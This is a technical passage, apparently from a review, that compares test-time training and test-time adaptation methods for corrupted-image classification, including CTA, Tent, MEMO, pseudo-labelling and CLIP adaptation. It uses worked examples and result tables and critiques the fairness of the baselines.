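*Negative transfer* means that learning a second task makes a network worse at the first. One possible cause is interference between the gradients of the two losses.

Suppose that the shared layers have only two parameters. The gradient of the classification loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of the auxiliary loss is (−2, 1). Their inner product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, and a negative value means that the gradients conflict. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the losses by approximately these amounts:

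| Gradient used for the step | Change in the parameters | Classification loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | (−0.03, −0.01) | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Sum of both, as in joint training | (−0.01, −0.02) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Auxiliary only, as in test-time training | (+0.02, −0.01) | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The joint step makes half as much progress on classification as a step on classification alone, and none on the auxiliary task. During testing the effect is worse, because there is no classification gradient to counter the auxiliary one, and the classification loss rises. (This is the reverse of the case in Sun and colleagues' theorem, which requires a positive inner product.)

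Conflicting gradients at one step don't necessarily make the finished network worse, because the gradients change throughout training and the second task may still lead to more useful features. The poor result of joint training with masked autoencoders could be due to conflicting gradients or to badly chosen training settings.

### Training two encoders separately

*CTA* tries to avoid the conflict by not training the two tasks together. It works in three stages:

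1. One ResNet-50 learns to classify, and another with the same architecture learns only the contrastive task.
2. A program freezes the classifier and trains the contrastive network to match its features. For each image, the two networks' features should be similar to each other and different from those of other images.
3. The frozen classification layer then takes its input from the aligned contrastive network. During testing, the program updates this network with the contrastive loss.

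| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on class labels, fixed | 65.99 | 42.93 | 25.45 |
| Aligned network, fixed | 71.73 | 46.66 | 24.69 |
| Aligned network, then updates (CTA) | 87.42 | 63.95 | 41.76 |

(TinyImageNet-C has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.)

On CIFAR-10-C, alignment accounts for 5.7 of the 21.4 points gained (27%), and updating accounts for the rest. The 71.73% is the best result from six temperature settings; the others gave 69.6% to 71.1%. On TinyImageNet-C, the aligned network was slightly worse than the supervised one before the updates. The middle row is therefore the right control for the updates, but *CTA* reports it in a separate table. Its main results table compares CTA with the supervised ResNet-50 and earlier test-time methods, but includes no jointly trained network without updates.

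Matching the classifier's features seems to help. When the researchers skipped that stage and instead trained a new classification layer on the frozen contrastive network, accuracy after updates was 4.5 points lower, at 82.94%.

The evidence that this works by avoiding conflict is weaker. To test it, *CTA* also trained a Y-shaped network jointly on classification and the contrastive task, then measured how far its features for each class lay from those the classification layer had learned to use. Over twenty rounds of updates, this distance rose from 83.0 to 107.5 in the Y-shaped network and fell from 192.1 to 190.4 in the aligned network. The rise is what the explanation predicts, but the aligned network started more than twice as far away, and distances in two different feature spaces may not be comparable. Accuracy would have been easier to interpret, but *CTA* doesn't report it for the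 Y-shaped network, either before or after the updates.

### Clusters, noisy features and a missing row

*CTA*'s main table includes three more methods that train an auxiliary task alongside classification.

Vargas Hakim, Osowiechi and colleagues (2023), in *ClusT3*, train small extra layers to sort the network's features into $K$ clusters. They maximise the mutual information between the features $X$ and the clusters $Z$:

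$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X).$$

$H(Z)$ is highest when the features are spread evenly across the clusters, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is lowest when the network confidently assigns each feature to one cluster. With two clusters and fully confident assignments, $H(Z) - H(Z\mid X)$ is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90:10 split. A corruption shifts the features, which tends to unbalance the clusters, and the updates are meant to restore the balance. This could fail if the test images are unbalanced, for example if a batch contains only trucks.

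*NC-TTT* (Osowiechi, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2024) adds weak and strong random noise to the features of training images and, as the auxiliary task, trains a small network to tell the two apart. During testing, it updates the encoder until this network classifies the features as similar to those of ordinary training images. According to *CTA*, the auxiliary task in ReC-TTT is to reconstruct features across two trained encoders and a frozen one.

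| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, level 5 (%) | Average | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Defocus blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on class labels, fixed | 66.0 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| ClusT3 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| TTT++ | 81.5 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| NC-TTT | 82.2 | 75.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| ReC-TTT | 82.9 | 72.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| CTA | 87.4 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

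The table reports the four earlier methods only after their updates. Their averages are 14 to 17 points above the supervised network's, but the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from joint training and how much from the updates. All four methods did worse than the supervised network on defocus and zoom blur, and the remedy depends on the cause. If joint training caused the loss, a smaller weight on the auxiliary loss or an earlier split between the branches might help. If the updates caused it, fewer or smaller steps might be enough. Adding a row for each jointly trained network without updates would help identify the cause.

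Vargas Hakim and colleagues compare ClusT3 with a network labelled "ResNet50" and with other test-time methods at severities 1 to 4. ClusT3 has the highest average accuracy at every level, and beats rotation-based test-time training by at least two points. But it is unclear from the label whether the ResNet-50 was trained on the clustering task, so these results don't settle the question either.

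Even the updated scores depend heavily on the test procedure. *CTA* lists TTT++ at 81.5% accuracy, while Liu and colleagues' own result is an error of 9.8%, or 90.2% accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues describe TTT++ as relying on a whole set of test images from the same distribution. *CTA* follows the settings of Osowiechi and colleagues, who restore the original network after every batch of 128 images, so TTT++ probably had far fewer images to learn from in *CTA*'s comparison.

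### Joint training or pre-training

A network can also learn an auxiliary task before classification instead of alongside it. In *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026) compared this pre-training with joint training for eight auxiliary tasks. In pre-training, a network first learned only the auxiliary task, and then a classification layer learned from the class labels. Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, but the masked autoencoder (MAE) was a vision transformer.

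The tests used clean CIFAR-10 images and images with noise of strength 0.1 and 0.5. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies, the first for pre-training and the second for joint training, both with all training labels available.

| Auxiliary task | Clean (%) | Noise 0.1 (%) | Noise 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorization | 50.9 / 91.0 | 39.9 / 87.8 | 26.1 / 28.6 |
| Rotation | 59.3 / 83.9 | 50.3 / 75.8 | 22.5 / 17.8 |
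| SimCLR | 72.7 / 82.5 | 72.0 / 81.7 | 52.7 / 57.7 |
| BYOL | 68.6 / 84.0 | 67.1 / 83.2 | 39.6 / 54.8 |
| MoCo | 82.1 / 89.4 | 77.9 / 87.1 | 21.6 / 30.7 |
| MAE | 59.2 / 83.4 | 57.2 / 78.6 | 22.9 / 27.1 |
| DINO | 65.4 / 80.8 | 63.2 / 79.9 | 25.0 / 53.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 51.6 / 68.8 | 51.4 / 67.8 | 46.6 / 52.5 |

(SimCLR is the contrastive task used in TTT++, and MoCo is a variant of it. DINO and Barlow Twins match two views of an image without contrasting them with other images.)

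Joint training won for all eight tasks at noise 0.1 and for all except rotation at 0.5. Its average lead was 19 points on clean images, 20 at noise 0.1 and 8 at noise 0.5. The lead was almost the same under mild noise as on clean images, which suggests that joint training here mostly improved the classifiers in general rather than their robustness to noise.

The design of the comparison also favours joint training. After pre-training, Munia and colleagues froze the feature layers and trained only a single linear layer on the class labels, whereas in joint training the labels shaped the whole network. This choice can matter a lot, since both of Gandelsman and colleagues' pre-trained networks beat their jointly trained one. Munia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table also has no network trained on class labels alone. Their best jointly trained network, at 91.0% on clean images, only matches the plain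 baseline of Sun and colleagues.

Munia and colleagues test on noise they call adversarial, at only two strengths, rather than on CIFAR-10-C. The caption of one chart describes noise in training as well as in testing, so the networks may have been trained on the kind of noise used to test them. Each result comes from a single random seed. Joint training with rotation scored 85.2% on clean images with half of the labels and 83.9% with all of them, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

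With only 10% of the labels, pre-training with SimCLR did slightly better than joint training, at 69.9% against 68.1% on clean images and 69.3% against 67.3% at noise 0.1. With colorization, joint training was still 33 points better on clean images. Which method does better therefore depends on the auxiliary task as well as the number of labels.

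## Test-time methods that need no auxiliary task, and fair comparison

Unlike test-time training, test-time adaptation starts from an ordinary classifier, so researchers can apply it to a network they have downloaded. Adapting a network often greatly improves its score on ImageNet-C. But most adaptation methods use many test images with the same corruption, while a jointly trained network uses only the image it has to classify.

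### New statistics for batch normalization

Batch normalization's fixed training statistics are a poor fit for foggy or noisy test images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced them with a mixture of training and test statistics:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the training mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean over $n$ test images, and the variance follows the same rule. The training statistics count as much as statistics from $N$ test images would. Suppose a channel has a mean of 3 on the training images and 6 on the test images. With $N=16$, one test image moves the mean to 3.2, eight move it to 4, and 64 move it to 5.4.

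On ImageNet-C, this lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4% with a single test image, 65.0% with eight, and 62.2% with all 50,000 images for a given corruption and severity. Most of the gain came with the first 32 images. The method doesn't change the network's filters, so they must still have been extracting useful information from the corrupted images, but that information reached the later layers on the wrong scale.

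Sun and colleagues used group normalization, so this method can't be applied to their model. Schneider and colleagues found that a fixed ResNet-50 with group normalization had an mCE of 72.4%, which is better than with fixed batch normalization but ten points worse than with batch normalization using new statistics.

The method needs test images that share a corruption. When the researchers shuffled all corruptions and severities together, new statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, while the fixed network with group normalization had an error of 57.3%. The method also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One ResNeXt-101 stayed at about 51.7% mCE, and a larger one got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%.

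### Lowering the entropy of the predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also re-estimate the statistics, and then train the network to make more confident predictions. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. If a classifier gives "cat", "chicken" and "dog" probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.81.

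For each batch of test images, the online version of Tent does the following:

1. It computes the normalization statistics from the batch and classifies the images.
2. It computes the average entropy of these predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on the learned scales and offsets of the normalization layers, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters.
4. It keeps the new values for the next batch.

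An offline version goes through the whole test set first and then classifies it again.

This procedure does not check whether the favoured class is correct. Doubling the three scores in the example lowers the entropy from 0.81 to 0.38 without changing the predicted class. If the picture shows a dog, the doubling also raises the classification loss from 2.3 to 3.9.

Tent works in practice because confident predictions are more often correct, as the researchers confirmed on CIFAR-100-C. However, a large fall in entropy is weak evidence of a large improvement, because the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in classification loss was only 0.22 over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

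Updating only a few parameters also matters. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues updated the whole network, it never did better than the fixed one. They use batches because a network that adapts to a single image can simply give all the probability to the class that was already most likely.

Later methods try to avoid learning from bad predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes how EATA skips images whose predictions have entropy above a threshold, because updating on them can make the classifier worse. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also warns that entropy minimization can let errors accumulate. SAR, which also builds on Tent, looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little, so that a bad update does less damage.

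Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, instead treat the network's own answer as if it were the label. This is called *pseudo-labelling*. Some of these labels are wrong, so they replace cross-entropy with

$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the pseudo-label and $q$ is 0.8 in their main experiments. This loss never exceeds 1.25, while cross-entropy grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A few doubtful labels therefore have less influence on the update.

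### Agreement between copies of one image

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, wanted a method that works on one image at a time. Their program makes $B$ altered copies $\tilde x_i$ of the test image with AugMix's operations, averages the network's predictions on them, and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p(y\mid\tilde x_i),\qquad \ell=H(\bar p).$$

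It then classifies the original image and restores the old parameters.

Averaging the predictions before computing the entropy gives a higher value when the copies disagree. Suppose there are two classes and two copies. If the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on both copies, the entropy of the average is 0.33. If it gives 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, each prediction is just as confident, but the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69. The update therefore pushes the network towards answers that are confident and the same for every copy.

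A control for MEMO is to average the predictions and skip the update. On CIFAR-10-C, averaging alone lowered a ResNet-26's error from 22.5% to 19.9%, and MEMO lowered it to 19.6%. Averaging therefore achieved about nine tenths of MEMO's gain without changing the network. On ImageNet-C, however, averaging alone made a ResNet-50 slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues write that MEMO improved on the baselines across all corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, but in their level-5 results the error rose from 24.1% to 26.4% on defocus blur and rose slightly on motion and zoom blur.

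### The number of test images

Several papers tested adaptation on a ResNet-50 with the same starting mCE of 76.7%. This table combines results from Zhang and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues (for 8 and 50,000 images), and Rusak and colleagues (for pseudo-labels).

| Method | Test images used together | Keeps its updates | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 1 | – | 76.7 |
| Average over altered copies | 1 | No | 77.9 |
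| New statistics | 1 | No | 71.4 |
| Tent | 1 | No | 70.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | No | 69.9 |
| New statistics | 8 | No | 65.0 |
| Tent | 64 | No | 64.7 |
| New statistics | 50,000 | No | 62.2 |
| Tent | 64 | Yes | 54.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 128, five passes through the test set | Yes | 50.5 |

The rows are almost in order of how much test data each method uses. With one image, the three methods that change the network are within 1.5 points of each other. Tent and MEMO both include new statistics here, so most of their improvement comes from that step. Access to more images explains much more of the range than the choice of loss.

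A fixed ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an mCE of 53.6%, lower than in every row of the table except the last. Online Tent lowered that network's mCE to 43.5%, so training-time augmentation and test-time adaptation combine well.

The pattern doesn't hold for every architecture. On a small vision transformer designed for robustness, MEMO reduced mCE from 49.4% to 40.6%, while online Tent reduced it only to 46.8%.

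### Joint training in MEMO's results

MEMO's CIFAR-10-C table lists an error of 22.8% for joint training and 22.5% for the plain ResNet-26, but the two results come from different groups. Zhang and colleagues trained the plain network themselves and copied the joint-training result from Sun and colleagues, whose own plain baseline had a higher error. The comparison therefore doesn't show that joint training makes a classifier worse. The errors on corrupted images are averages over 15 corruptions, calculated from the published tables.

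| Error (%) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, Sun and colleagues | 8.9 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| Joint training, Sun and colleagues | 8.1 | 14.6 | 21.8 | 33.3 |
| Test-time training, standard, Sun and colleagues | 7.9 | 14.0 | 20.5 | 31.0 |
| Plain baseline, Zhang and colleagues | 9.2 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 32.7 |
| MEMO, Zhang and colleagues | 7.3 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 29.7 |

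The two plain baselines have closely matched architectures, both with group normalization, yet they differ by 1.9 points at level 5, more than the 1.3 points that joint training gained over its own baseline. The table shows that a second group's plain network can match or beat the first group's jointly trained one on corrupted images, but because the baselines differ this much, it can't show that joint training is harmful.

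The comparison between MEMO and standard test-time training is fairer because both methods adapt to one image and then reset, and their networks had nearly equal starting errors over all severities. MEMO lowered error by 2.9 points and test-time training by 1.3. Some of MEMO's advantage may come from its stronger image alterations, since its gain was 2.3 points with only cropping and mirroring. A jointly trained network might also benefit from averaging its predictions over altered copies, which neither group tried.

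### Tent's comparison with test-time training

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues ran test-time training themselves, using a ResNet-26 with batch normalization and batches of 128 images. All the adapted networks in this comparison could process the test images before making their final predictions.

| Error at level 5 (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Test-time training | 17.5 | 45.0 |
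| New statistics | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, test-time training reduced error by 23.3 points compared with the fixed network. Re-estimating the statistics alone reduced it by 23.5 points, without joint training or gradient steps. The researchers say they re-estimated the statistics for all test-time adaptation methods. If that includes test-time training, its rotation updates may have added nothing here.

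On CIFAR-100-C, test-time training was 2.4 points worse than re-estimating the batch normalization statistics on test data. The comparison doesn't include the jointly trained network without test-time updates, so it is unclear whether joint training or the updates caused the difference.

Rusak and colleagues also compared pseudo-labelling with test-time training on ImageNet-C at level 5, using an 18-layer residual network. Pseudo-labelling reached an error of 61.85%, and they report that test-time training lowered the error from 68.8% to 66.26%. The 66.26% matches Sun and colleagues' result for the online version, but the 68.8% matches neither of their fixed networks, which had errors of 86.6% (plain) and 85.6% (jointly trained). It may have come from the wrong column, since 68.8% was the online version's *accuracy* on clean images. Compared with the jointly trained network, online test-time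 training lowered the error by 19.3 points, not 2.5.

The final errors are still worth comparing, but with some caution. The pseudo-labelling network went through the test set four times and could use new batch statistics, whereas the online version of test-time training went through it once and used group normalization.

### What each method may use

| Method | Altered training | Test images used for a prediction | Does the order of images matter? | What changes at test time | Extra computation at test time |
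|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | No | That image | No | Nothing | None |
| Joint training | Yes | That image | No | Nothing | None |
| Test-time training, standard | Yes | That image | No | Shared layers | Ten steps on a batch of copies |
| Test-time training, online | Yes | That image and all earlier ones | Yes | Shared layers | One step on a batch of copies |
| New statistics | No | A batch, or one image | Only through the make-up of the batch | Normalization statistics | Almost none |
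| Tent, online | No | A batch and all earlier ones | Yes | Statistics, scales and offsets | One gradient per image |
| MEMO | No | That image | No | All parameters, plus statistics if the network has batch normalization | One step on 32 or 64 copies |
| Pseudo-labels | No | Usually the whole test set | Yes | Statistics, scales and offsets | One or more training passes |

Joint training and the plain baseline use the same information and compute at test time, so their scores are comparable if the architecture and augmentation match. Standard test-time training and MEMO can also be reasonably compared, because each adapts to one image. Online test-time training and online Tent are less comparable. Both learn from earlier images, but Tent also uses the other images in the current batch, so even its first test image benefits from dozens of others.

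A method that doesn't alter training can be used when the training data are private or retraining is too expensive, a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Joint training has the advantages that its extra computation happens before deployment and its prediction for an image doesn't depend on what other users have submitted.

### An unfair comparison, step by step

On CIFAR-10-C at level 5, joint training has an error of 33.3%, from Sun and colleagues, and Tent has an error of 14.3%. Both results use 26-layer residual networks and the same corruptions. Tent appears better by 19.0 points.

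But Tent could use 10,000 images with the same corruption before making its final predictions, while the jointly trained network had one image at a time. Computing new statistics with the same access to test images, and no gradient steps, gives an error of 17.3%. That is 16.0 points below joint training, so entropy minimization accounts for the remaining 3.0 points of Tent's 19.0-point lead. With the same access, test-time training has an error of 17.5%, 3.2 points higher than Tent's.

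Even the 16.0 points can't be attributed to one cause, because the normalization and the training runs also differ. A proper test would train a plain and a jointly trained network, both with batch normalization, then test each one fixed, with new normalization statistics, and with Tent. New statistics might remove the harm that joint training did on noise in Sun and colleagues' batch-normalization test, but they might equally remove its large benefit on contrast. The comparisons above don't include this test, so they can't show whether joint training still helps a classifier that adapts.

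### When adaptation does worse than a fixed model

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 adaptation methods with shared code and settings. The methods adapt CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. The main model's image encoder was a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer.

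On ImageNet-C at level 5, fixed CLIP had an accuracy of 25.5%. Of the 23 methods in the main comparison, seven did worse, two of them falling below 5%. The researchers then added Tent, SAR and DeYO, which were designed for ordinary classifiers.

| Accuracy (%) | Average of four natural shifts | ImageNet-C, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed CLIP | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPS | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | 60.9 | 23.0 |
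| BCA | 57.6 | 3.9 |
| BATCLIP | 57.5 | 30.9 |
| Tent | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| SAR | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 35.0 |

TPS adjusts CLIP's representation of each class, and ZERO takes a vote over altered copies of the image. Both helped on natural shifts, such as new photographs and drawings, but on Gaussian noise ZERO's accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 13.3% for unadapted CLIP. DeYO, which updates the normalization layers on selected images, was best on corruptions but gained less than a point on natural shifts. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that these layers control, while natural shifts mostly do not.

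A method that works well with one network may not work well with another. BATCLIP, which also updates normalization layers, was the best of the 23 methods with the vision transformer. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 11.3% to 3.2%, and on clean images from 58.2% to 36.4%.

The study also shows that accuracy can fall quickly when a method keeps its updates from one image to the next. TPT adjusts the words of CLIP's text prompt and normally resets after every image. When the researchers removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Longer intervals between resets caused larger losses. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure in preliminary tests of MEMO without resets, where the network could end up giving every image the same label with full confidence.

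Such a collapse is easy to miss if the test is short or the network is reset for each corruption. Researchers can detect it by reporting accuracy over time and running the fixed model on the same stream. Settings must also be chosen carefully, since changing the learning rate alone moved accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. Users can't directly determine the best value from unlabelled test images.

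Most of these experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between methods are uncertain, but the largest failures are too big to be explained by the choice of seed.

### Time and memory

Benchmark scores normally don't account for how long a method takes, but a camera may produce images faster than the method can process them. In the CLIP study, TPT needed 0.35 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU. If a new image arrived every 0.2 seconds, TPT could process only 57% of them, and the rest would have to be classified by the fixed model or skipped. The user's accuracy would then be lower than the benchmark score suggests if TPT helped on those images.

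DiffTPT, which generates extra views with an image-generation model, took 21 seconds per image. Most of the methods that avoid gradient steps took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. Memory use ranged from 0.75 GiB for fixed CLIP to 3.8 GiB for TPT and 8.5 GiB for BATCLIP.

Extra computation improved accuracy only modestly. In one test, raising TPT's updates from one step per image to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took about 15 times as long. For MEMO, Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.97 seconds per image with 64 altered copies and 0.10 seconds with four, compared with 0.025 seconds for computing new statistics from a single image. Most of MEMO's time went to computing the altered copies, which their code didn't do in parallel.

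### Results from 2025 and 2026

Han, Park and colleagues report some of the lowest recent errors on ImageNet-C for a ViT-B/16 in *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025). Their method, AWS, compares the features of images within a batch, keeps the features close to those of the original model, and trains the original and adapted models on each other's predictions. They tested it on the 15 corruptions in sequence, at level 5, in batches of 64 images. They used one model trained on ImageNet's labels and another, DINO, which learned its features without labels.

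| Error on ImageNet-C, level 5 (%) | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| CoTTA | 54.8 | 71.1 |
| PETAL | 52.3 | 71.9 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 67.3 |
| SAR | 45.2 | 66.6 |
| Continual-MAE | 42.5 | – |
| AWS | 39.4 | 53.0 |

CoTTA and PETAL train the model to agree with a slowly changing copy of itself. Both did worse than the fixed DINO model, especially on noise. CoTTA's error was 98.2% on Gaussian noise, compared with 85.7% without adaptation. Han and colleagues attribute such failures to DINO's lower initial accuracy, which produces too many wrong pseudo-labels.

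AWS's 16.4-point gain on the model trained with labels is large, but the published 39.4% equals the best result the researchers found when they searched over settings on ImageNet-C. Choosing settings on the four extra corruptions would have been a stricter test. The order of the stream may also add to the gain, because ImageNet-C repeats the same photographs under every corruption. A model that keeps its updates can process a photograph many times before the last test, though never with its label.

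The starting model matters at least as much as the adaptation method. Without adaptation, CLIP reaches 25.5% accuracy at level 5, while a model with the same type of image network trained on ImageNet's labels reaches 44.2%. This 18.7-point difference is larger than the gain from either AWS or DeYO. The best adapted CLIP reaches 35.0%, still well below the unadapted ImageNet-trained model.

Larger models reach even lower errors. In 2021, Rusak and colleagues adapted EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained partly on 300 million extra images, and reduced its mCE from 28.3% to 22.0%. These mCEs can't be compared directly with the level-5 errors of AWS.

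The fixed baseline in these newer papers is usually the starting model without updates, which doesn't show what altered training could achieve. The CLIP study includes one result from altered training in an appendix, for CoOp, which learns the words of the prompt from a few labelled images and then stays fixed. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 28.7%, higher than 19 of the 23 adaptation methods in the main comparison. None of these papers includes a jointly trained version of the same model in its ImageNet-C comparisons.

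Some recent methods combine altered training with adaptation during the test. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) add small trainable layers to a frozen model and train them before the test to move the model's internal features for a corrupted image closer to those for a cleaner version. During the test, the online version adjusts only the strength of each correction. On CIFAR-100-C at level 5, a version that used no clean images reached 74.9% accuracy with a ViT-B/16, 13.3 points above the original model. The original model is only a plain baseline. The counterpart of joint training is the model with its added layers trained and their strengths fixed, which the method also allows.
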